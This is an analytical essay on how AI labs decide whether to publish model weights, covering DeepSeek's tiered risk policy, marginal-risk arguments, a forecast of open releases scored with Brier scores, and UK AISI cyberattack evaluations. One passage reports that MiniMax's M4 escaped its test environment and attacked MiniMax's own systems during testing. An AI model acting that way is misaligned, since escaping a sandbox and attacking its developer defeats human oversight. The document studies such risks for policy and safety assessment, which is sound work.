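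The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. DeepSeek looks at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that can deceive but shows no tendency to do so counts as less dangerous than one with both the ability and the tendency.

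In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns it to one of three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the definitions.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety assessment |
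| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek would never accept. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网.

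TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not decide its tier. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at finding software flaws could be placed in L3 for that ability alone. Any flagship that leads the open models overall will probably match them in at least one risk area, so the committee is likely to vote on most of DeepSeek's ambitious releases.

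The committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has also promised to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it released the model. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin, so an outsider would learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient but not how wide it was.

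Nobody outside DeepSeek can enforce its policy. 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. Liang Wenfeng controls the company, and most or all of the committee's members are his employees. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### How the tiers move

Suppose the best open model scores 85 on a scale of cyberattack ability, the best closed model scores 100, and DeepSeek has three unreleased models that score 80, 90 and 101. The model scoring 80 is in L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. The model scoring 90 is in L2, and the one scoring 101 is in L3.

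The committee approves the model at 90, and DeepSeek publishes it. The best open model is now at 90, which changes the position of other firms that use the same rule. The table tracks the three models and two rival models through this release and then the launch of a stronger closed model at 110.

| Model | At the start | After DeepSeek publishes the 90 | After a closed model reaches 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
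| DeepSeek's 80 | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| A rival's 88 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| DeepSeek's 90 | L2 | Published | Published |
| Another rival's 94 | L2 | L2 | L2 |
| DeepSeek's 101 | L3 | L3 | L2 |

The firm whose model scores 88 no longer needs a committee, although the model is as dangerous as before. The model that scores 94 stays in L2, but it now exceeds the best open model by four points instead of nine, so its owner can more easily argue that publishing it adds little. If that firm does publish, the threshold for the next firm rises to 94.

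Launching the closed model at 110 loosens the rule for the model at 101, even though nobody can download the new model. This comparison with closed models is the odder part of the policy, because the closed model has filters and a developer who can monitor its users, while a downloadable model at 101 has neither. The closed model's existence therefore does little to make the downloadable one safe.

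Red lines are supposed to stop this drift because they are fixed. If DeepSeek's red line is at 105, the model scoring 101 is four points below it, and the committee must decide whether that margin is enough. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above. If a careless rival released a model scoring 107, a DeepSeek model scoring 106 would fall into L1 despite being over the red line, and only the ordinary assessment could stop it.

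The middle tier is also wide. Open models are six to seven months behind on cyber tests, so a model in L2 could be half a year ahead of anything attackers can already download.

### Meta's frameworks

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its strongest models. Meta started with disasters it wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended company network or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little training, and worked out what an attacker would need to cause each one.

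Meta rates a model "critical" if it would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in its planned deployment. Meta would then stop developing the model. A model rated "high" would help an attacker significantly but not be enough by itself. Meta would keep it within a small research team until it had lowered the risk. Meta can release a model rated "moderate".

The word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the test, since a model does not uniquely enable an attack that other available tools make possible. Because the test also refers to deployment, the same model can pass as an API and fail as a download, as it can under DeepSeek's separate approvals. Unlike DeepSeek, Meta did not write a rule about the best open model into its levels, so a rival's release changes a rating only if Meta's experts decide that it does.

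A safety framework that outsiders cannot check is weak evidence of restraint. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its framework. Özcan and colleagues noted that the framework did not promise one. A year later Meta replaced that framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control, and launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights.

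Alexandr Wang gave two reasons for keeping Meta's strongest models closed, safety and capability. The second is ambiguous, because a very capable model is both more dangerous and more valuable to its owner. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, which fits the safety explanation. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had overtaken the model by then, so it was worth less to Meta and added less danger. Each of these changes would have been enough to explain the release.

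### OpenAI's test before gpt-oss

Testing a model without filters shows what it can do at release, but not what it can do after someone has retrained it to cause harm. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, assuming a well-funded attacker would do the same. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the best open models of the time.

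The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its own "High" threshold for dangerous ability. It did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests but did not substantially raise the overall level among them. OpenAI had outside experts review the method, and it published the study with the weights.

The gpt-oss study combined a fixed limit with a test of marginal risk, and the model passed both. It is the most informative test any firm has described before opening a model, because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights. But it covers only the training methods of 2025. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can apply better methods later, so a result just under the threshold would have left too little margin.

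Like DeepSeek, OpenAI, a closed firm, allows for rivals' behaviour in its general safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, although it has promised to say so publicly and to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Google, Mistral and the Chinese labs

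When Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, it argued that the marginal risk was negligible because stronger open models were already available. For its flagship models, Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company must protect the weights more closely against theft. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so these levels also limit openness, even where this is not explicit in the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar security rules.

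At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai both signed international commitments to publish a framework with limits on intolerable risk. As of July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral had described only a system for moderating users' inputs, with no further tests of dangerous capabilities. That system does not apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Mistral has since signed the European code, whose safety chapter requires a written framework for its most powerful models. Z.ai had published no framework by the end of 2025.

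Moonshot's clearest safety measure so far is removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) says that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse, but gives no details.

The start-up MiniMax has gone further with M4, a 2.74-trillion-weight model it launched in early December. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that MiniMax will publish the weights after its own and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Meanwhile, it sells the model through its API. MiniMax describes M4 as at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models in most of the tasks it examined, so the model would probably need at least the L2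 procedure on DeepSeek's scale.

MiniMax has been unusually specific about the danger. It reports that in its tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weakness, found many serious flaws in widely used software, and combined flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. Ma says MiniMax has restricted some abilities in the general release and will offer them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions.

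The arrangement also benefits MiniMax commercially, because no other host can sell M4 while the weights are private. The model is large enough to need a licence under China's draft export catalogue, and the limits on its hacking ability may be due as much to the catalogue as to MiniMax's own judgement.

### For and against marginal risk

Marginal risk is a sensible starting point. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, a firm that keeps its own private deprives customers of a useful product and defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, without hindering attackers. It is also easier to compare two models than to estimate the total harm either will cause.

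How much restraint achieves depends on how soon someone else releases an equivalent model:

harm avoided ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equivalent release

If releasing a model's weights would add $10 million of harm a month and a rival will release a comparable model in three months, waiting until then avoids about $30 million of harm. Waiting avoids no harm if the rival has already released its model. Even a short delay can have lasting value, because software firms can use the time to repair flaws that the model would have exposed.

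The calculation can be self-defeating, though. Each firm has to guess what its rivals will do, and a firm that wants to publish tends to assume that a rival is about to. If three firms think this way, all three publish early, and each can cite the other two as justification.

The rising baseline is a problem even when every firm is honest. If eight firms in turn each publish a model that raises total expected harm by 10%, and each considers 10% acceptable, the total rises to about 2.1 times its original level (1.1⁸) without any firm breaking its rule. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Under a marginal test, the least careful company's release also becomes the baseline by which more careful companies judge their own models.

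Two models with equal scores can pose different levels of danger. If one needs a rack of expensive chips and the other runs on a home computer, far more people can misuse the second, but a comparison based only on ability would treat it as adding no danger. Such a comparison would also miss that hosting sites could remove one dangerous model more easily than ten.

A firm could instead measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a particular date. In the example above, a limit of five points over the original 85 would have allowed the model scoring 90 and blocked the one scoring 94. But the firm would then refuse to release models weaker than those its customers can already download, which would hurt the firm without improving safety. A fixed baseline works only if most firms adopt the same one. DeepSeek's combination of moving tiers and fixed red lines is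 a reasonable compromise for a single firm, but it would be safer if the red lines also applied to L1.

### Whether any firm has held back weights for safety

The clearest cases of firms withholding weights for safety reasons involve models with little commercial value. When Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, it released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights but held back one with 34 billion, saying it had not had time to test its safety sufficiently. Meta gave away the larger, stronger version the same day, so it cannot have been protecting revenue. A month earlier it had withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate voices, citing the risk of misuse, even though it published much of its other research and sold no speech service.

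OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019 is nearly as clear an example of safety concerns holding back a release, because the company had nothing to sell at the time. Critics still suspected that its warnings about misuse were partly publicity. OpenAI published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025, it postponed gpt-oss for further safety tests just before the planned launch, and released it 25 days later.

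No comparable case exists for a flagship that a firm was selling. Safety and profit usually favor the same choice for such a model. Habibi found that a firm's lead over the best open model predicts whether it will stay closed, and marginal risk also depends on that lead. When an open rival catches up, the firm has less revenue to protect and its own release adds less danger. A firm that closed for profit and one that closed for safety would therefore reopen at about the same time, as Meta did in October 2026.

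The two motives come apart only when a model's commercial strength differs from its strength in the dangerous areas.

| | Trails open models in dangerous abilities | Leads open models in dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Trails open models commercially** | Both motives favour opening | Profit favours opening, safety favours withholding |
| **Leads open models commercially** | Profit favours withholding, safety allows opening | Both motives favour withholding |

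A firm that withheld an otherwise unremarkable model because it was exceptionally good at designing pathogens would be giving up adoption for safety. A firm that cited safety to withhold an excellent office assistant with no unusual ability in hacking or biology would probably be using safety as a pretext. DeepSeek rates each area separately, so its future decisions could provide cases of both kinds if it reports the ratings.

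A firm's safety explanation for delaying a release is more credible if the firm wrote the rule before it had the model, names the ability that caused the delay, lets outsiders test for it, and says what would change its mind. MiniMax meets several of these conditions with M4, and its promise is easy to check because the outside evaluation should appear and the weights should follow within weeks. If the evaluation finds no serious problem but the weights stay private, revenue becomes the more likely motive. Wang's explanation of Meta's policy meets fewer of the conditions, since Wang named no particular ability and didn't say what would lead Meta to release the weights.

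Firms can use safety as a pretext for releasing weights as well as for withholding them. A start-up that needs publicity can choose a comparison that makes its model look safe, test only briefly and announce that the model poses no marginal risk. Outsiders should therefore want to see the tests behind a release as much as those behind a refusal. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one of the few such studies they can read.

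Removing a dangerous ability is better evidence of a firm's caution than delaying a release, because customers may lose something they would have paid for. Moonshot took that risk when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's knowledge of attacks, which may also have made the model worse at finding flaws in users' own code. But the draft export catalogue was only weeks old, so Moonshot could have done this out of fear of the ministry.

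## A combined forecast, tested on past decisions

A forecaster can turn each force (competitive position, revenue, nationality) into a simple rule, apply it to past launches, and count how often it correctly predicts whether the firm released the weights. This test doesn't require knowing firms' motives, which are hard to determine for most release decisions. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills out of caution or fear of the ministry, but they can see whether it released the weights.

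### The question

The question is whether the public will be able to download the weights of a firm's new flagship model, under any licence, within 90 days of its launch. The launch is the first day the public can use the model or buy access to it. A leading closed model stays ahead of the open ones for roughly 90 days, so a firm that releases the weights later keeps much of the revenue it would earn from a closed model.

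A few cases are borderline. RedMonk counts 96 days for Llama 3.1, but it starts from Meta's announcement of the model, which was still in training. Nobody outside Meta could use the largest version until Meta published it, so Llama 3.1 counts as a yes, on day zero. Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 on 16 March 2025 and published the weights 106 days later, so it counts as a no, although Baidu had promised before the launch to release them.

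Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to classify, so the test leaves it out. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta planned to open the model, and Meta did so 66 days later under the name Muse Spark Open, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The answer is yes only if Meta launched the model on or after 17 July.

### How often firms repeat their last choice

The simplest forecast is that a firm will do what it did last time. This can be checked with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose. Each edition also records whether a developer's flagship model had open weights. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found open flagships at three of ten developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found them at six of fourteen, and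 *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) at five of thirteen.

The table follows the developers that appear in consecutive editions and adds the position of eight firms in December 2026.

| Period | Developers compared | Kept their policy | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 8 | 8 | None |
| 2024 to 2025 | 9 | 6 | AI21 Labs and IBM opened, Mistral closed |
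| 2025 to December 2026 | 8 | 4 | Amazon and Mistral opened, Alibaba and Meta closed |

In total, 18 of the 25 comparisons were repeats. But in the first period, the index scored AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same model twice, so those three comparisons involved no new decision. Excluding them leaves 15 repeats in 22 comparisons, or 68%.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI never changed their choice and account for eight of the 15 repeats. The other developers repeated their last choice in seven of 14 cases, so for them the last choice predicted the next no better than chance.

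The share of repeats fell from one period to the next, but the periods also grew from a few months to a year and a half, giving firms more time to change their policies. The last row omits AI21 Labs, IBM, Midjourney, Writer and xAI. If all five kept their May 2025 policies, the row would show nine repeats among 13 firms instead of four among eight.

Snapshots also miss some reversals. Alibaba changed its policy three times, but comparing its open status in the 2025 index with its closed status now shows only one change. A count of individual launches shows all three.

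### Twenty flagship launches

The next table lists twenty launches by ten firms. "At the front" means the model was the best available or about level with the best. Every other model counts as behind, and the table gives its lag in days where Raschka measured it. "Last flagship" gives the answer to the same 90-day question for the firm's previous flagship.

| Date | Firm and model | Last flagship | Position at launch | Main source of money | Open within 90 days |
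|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Closed | At the front | Models | No |
| Jul 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | Researchers only | Behind | Advertising | Yes |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral, Large | Open | Behind | Models | No |
| Mar 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 | Closed | At the front | Models | No |
| Jul 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Open | Behind, 71 days | Advertising | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek, V3 | Open | Behind | Founder's hedge fund | Yes |
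| Mar 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | At the front | Advertising | No |
| May 2025 | Mistral, Medium 3 | Open | Behind | Models | No |
| Jul 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Closed | Behind | Models | Yes |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Closed | At the front | Models | No |
| Sep 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Open | Behind | Shopping and cloud | No |
| Nov 2025 | Baidu, Ernie 5.0 | Open too late | Behind | Advertising | No |
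| Dec 2025 | Mistral, Large 3 | Closed | Behind | Models and support | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Open | Behind | Advertising | No |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Open | Behind | Founder's hedge fund | Yes |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Closed | At the front | Models | No |
| Jul 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Open | Behind, 95 days | Models | Yes |
| Aug 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Closed | Behind | Shopping and cloud | Yes |
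| Oct 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | Open | Behind | Models and support | Yes |
| Dec 2026 | Amazon, Ergo | Closed | Behind, 175 days | Shopping and cloud | Yes |

Ten of the 20 launches led to open weights. All ten releases came within 23 days of the launch, so a 30-day limit would give the same results. A firm that has not released the weights in the first month usually does not release them soon after.

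Amazon's Ergo is the newest case. Amazon had sold its own models only as a service until 1 December 2026, when it launched Ergo and published its weights the same day (Amazon, 2026). Ergo solved 65% of Amazon's private set of work tasks, more than any other open model Amazon tested, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% and GPT-6 Astra 81%. Amazon also has a complement to sell. It optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

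### Four simple rules

Each rule below gives a yes or no for every launch in the table. The first row is a baseline.

| Forecast | Right in the first ten | Right in the last ten | Right in all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Repeat the last choice | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Open if models are not the main source of money | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Open if the firm is Chinese | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Open if the firm is behind | 8 | 7 | 15 |

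Predicting that a firm will repeat its last choice is less accurate on this list (55%) than in the index (68%). The list probably has too many reversals, because it consists of well-documented launches and reversals attract more coverage than repeated choices.

The revenue rule was right eight times out of ten until August 2025 and only four times after that. The idea behind it is sound. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can pay for models out of advertising, while other labs depend on API margins and subscriptions. But being able to afford to give a model away doesn't make a firm want to. From late 2025 Mistral and Moonshot, which depend on income from models, opened their flagships, while Alibaba, Baidu and Meta, which have other income, each closed one.

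At first, a firm's nationality was also a good predictor of whether it would open its weights, but it later stopped helping. Five of the last ten launches broke the nationality rule, and three of those five were open releases from France and the United States.

The rule about position was right in 15 of 20 launches, and its five mistakes were all launches by firms that were behind but stayed closed. No firm at the front published its flagship's weights. Among firms that were behind, the other three rules add almost nothing to the forecast. In those 15 launches, firms whose last flagship was open published their weights five times out of nine, and the others did so five times out of six. Chinese firms published theirs five times out of seven, and the rest five times out of eight.

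The position rule depends on where the forecaster sets the cutoff for the frontier. If the table counted Muse Spark as a frontier model, as The Decoder's headline *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* does, the rule would be right about it. But Muse Spark was five points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was only three points behind when it came out. Any cutoff that includes Muse Spark therefore includes Kimi K3 too. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so the rule would be wrong about that model and its score would stay at 15 at best. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored the same 52 points as Muse Spark in the same month, but DeepSeek published its weights while Meta kept Muse Spark's closed.

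Adding another launch can also change the count. Meta was behind when it launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, and it kept the weights private for about 90 days. With that launch included, the rule is right in 15 of 21 cases.

### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no rule treats a near-certain case and a toss-up alike. A forecaster who gives a probability can do better, and the usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each event, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

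Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Suppose that in April 2026 someone gave a 65% chance that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark within 90 days. Meta did not, so the score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225. Amazon did publish Ergo, so the same 65% forecast for it scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. A forecaster's result is the average score over many events, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

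The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The second part is luck that no forecaster can remove. If firms that are behind publish 65% of the time, a forecaster who knew this would still average 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 on those firms. Forecasters therefore can't expect scores near zero, and a good score on this question is between 0.15 and 0.20.

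### Combining the rules

One way to combine the four rules is to let each of them vote. If v is the number of rules that predict an open release, the forecast is

p = (v + 1)/6

The chance that a firm opens its weights is 17% with zero votes for open and 83% with all four. The formula treats the rules equally and does not need to be fitted to the data.

The alternative is to use position alone but estimate the chances from past launches. Of the first ten launches, four came from firms at the front, and none of these led to open weights. The other six came from firms behind, and four of these did. A standard correction adds one to the number of open releases and two to the number of launches, which keeps small samples from giving 0% or 100%. The estimated chance of open weights is then (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 17% at the front and (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 62.5% behind. The last ten launches played no part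 in the estimate, so they can be used to test it.

For comparison, the table also turns each simple rule into a forecast of 80% or 20%.

| Forecast | First ten | Last ten | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeat the last choice | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Open if models are not the main source of money | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Open if Chinese | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
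| Open if behind | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Four rules voting equally | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Position, with chances from the first ten | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In August 2025 the vote had the best score so far, so someone comparing these methods would have chosen it. On later launches it did worse than predicting 50% every time. All four rules wrongly predicted that Alibaba would publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, and three wrongly predicted that Meta would publish those of Muse Spark. Position alone had a worse score than the vote at first but did better on new launches, where it scored 0.20, slightly better than predicting 50% every time.

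### Launches that are still undecided

With all twenty launches counted, the same method gives a 14% chance that a firm at the front will release its weights and a 65% chance for a firm behind. These estimates apply before a launch. Afterwards, the firm's own announcement is usually more informative. Moonshot (Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro), Alibaba (Qwen3.8-Max) and Mistral (Large 4) said at launch or soon after that the weights would follow, and all four releases came within 23 days. With the same correction for small samples, the estimated chance that a firm keeps such a promise is 5/6, or 83%.

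Three recent flagships are still within their 90-day windows. The last column is a judgement based first on the formula, then on what each firm has said.

| Model | Last day | From position alone | With the firm's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Wonder | 10 January 2027 | 14% | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 14 February 2027 | 65% | 15% |
| MiniMax's M4 | Early March 2027 | 65% | 75% |

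Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights when it launched the model on 12 October (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). By 21 October, Kitson had reported that Meta wanted to keep it proprietary. Alibaba has promised to release the weights of only the smaller Qwen4 models. If Qwen4-Max is still closed on 9 December, its 23rd day, 15% will be too high an estimate of its chance of release. MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights, but only after an outside safety evaluation. None of the four promises that firms kept depended on such an evaluation.

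### Published forecasts

In April 2026 ChinaTalk forecast that China's AI companies were going closed. It gave no probability, so scoring the forecast means choosing one. Chinese firms launched at least eight flagships over the following seven months. They published the weights of seven (DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro), while Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. If the forecast is taken to mean a 30% chance of an open release, it scores 0.44, much worse than forecasting 50% every time.

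The eight leave out ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, which tend to keep their best models private. If each had launched one closed flagship in the same months, the score would improve to 0.34, which is still poor.

ChinaTalk also expected open models to come from firms not quite at the Chinese frontier, but Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model when Moonshot published it. ChinaTalk would have been very surprised if the state had put in the billions needed to support open models. State-owned investors have since put roughly $4 billion into DeepSeek, although they bought shares rather than giving a subsidy.

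ChinaTalk's argument holds up better on licences, which the 90-day question doesn't cover. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, whereas GLM-5.3, two months later, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also came with stricter terms than their makers' earlier open models. Firms did need money, as ChinaTalk said, and most responded by charging or restricting large users while still publishing the weights.

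One reader replied that the article described "the first blip in a long, slow transition" to a mixture of open and closed models. The reader expected the transition to take years and China to keep publishing more open models than the United States. Expressed as a 60% chance of an open release, this forecast scores 0.19 on the eight launches. But a forecast of a mixture is hard to get wrong, because the Chinese industry was already a mixture in April 2026. The Strategist's prediction that some Chinese models will close has the same weakness.

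Forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome have done badly. In 2024 Zuckerberg expected Llama to be the industry's most advanced model starting in 2025, but it was not. RedMonk, which sells no models, observed in September that delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights seemed to be getting longer. Since then, Amazon has released weights on launch day, Moonshot after 12 days and Mistral after 23.

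A prediction market would supply the probability and the date that ChinaTalk left out. Its price on the day before a launch could serve as the forecast in the Brier formula. Whoever writes the contract would have to specify whether altered versions, such as the public Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4, count as the flagship.

### How much the scores prove

A coin would be right at least 15 times out of 20 about 2% of the time, but the position rule is the best of four rules, and at least one of four coins would do that well about 8% of the time. Whoever chose the rules also already knew the history. It would be easy to fix the rule's error on Muse Spark by adding a clause, for instance that a firm closes its model when it sells access and clearly beats the best open model, which combines Habibi's finding with Meta's record. But that clause would be wrong about Kimi K3. A proper test needs launches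 that haven't happened yet.

The twenty launches also amount to fewer than twenty independent cases, because they come from only ten firms, with four from Mistral alone, and firms react to each other. DeepSeek's R1 pushed Z.ai, Baidu and probably Moonshot towards openness within months, and Alibaba published its largest model soon after Kimi K3 came out. If one event moved several firms, the table counts a single cause more than once. A similar event could push the next several launches towards closed weights, and the position rule would get them all wrong.

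A list of open releases cannot correct for this. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has 18 entries from February 2023 to August 2026. Eleven are Chinese, including every entry since September 2025. The timeline shows who led in open models, but a forecaster also needs the launches that were not followed by an open release.

### Lead and danger

Either revenue or danger could explain the strongest pattern in the table, because both grow with a firm's lead. Firms often cite both. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it released GPT-4 without describing its design or training data. Alexandr Wang gave similar reasons for Meta in October 2026.

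More launches of the same kind would not help. Suppose the chance of an open release is

P(open) = a − b × lead − d × danger

where the lead is in months and b and d measure how much each factor matters. If danger simply grows with the lead, so that danger = k × lead, then

P(open) = a − (b + dk) × lead

and the data can reveal only the sum b + dk. If each month of lead lowers the chance by ten points, the whole effect might come from revenue, or the whole effect from danger, and the past launches would look identical. A forecaster can ignore the difference for as long as lead and danger move together.

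However, a firm that is three months behind today has a far more capable model than one that was three months behind in 2024. Amazon's Ergo, about half a year behind, beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models, on Amazon's private tasks. If the absolute level of danger had been holding firms back, those behind should have published their weights less often as models improved. But two thirds of the launches from behind led to open weights in both the first ten launches (four of six) and the last ten (six of nine).

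Fifteen launches are too few to rule out a modest effect, and firms may have judged none of these models too dangerous to open. M4, which attacked MiniMax's own systems in tests, may come closer to that threshold.

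## What to expect as models reach dangerous capabilities

Few of the models in those twenty launches could have done serious harm by themselves. The best closed models now can, at least through cyberattacks, and open models have trailed them by a fairly steady margin. The two things to forecast are therefore when an open developer will have an equally dangerous model and whether it will publish the weights.

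### What closed models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks each contained a weak path for a model to find, but this one has none and uses many recommended defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

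Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

Nobody defended Zero Energy during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what OpenAI's customers can do. They are a better guide to what people could do with downloaded weights.

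OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI's results support it for both models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware by the security research firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still solved none in the hardest group.

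Developers warned about biological risks earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies described their safeguards as a precaution, since neither had proof that its model could provide such help.

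### What tests of open models found

Before Zero Energy, AISI's main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The table combines results from AISI's first test of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

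| Model | Weights | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing the attack programs themselves. The two institutes gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

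DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, but a full-length attempt cost only about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with a weak, cheap model can afford to try many more targets.

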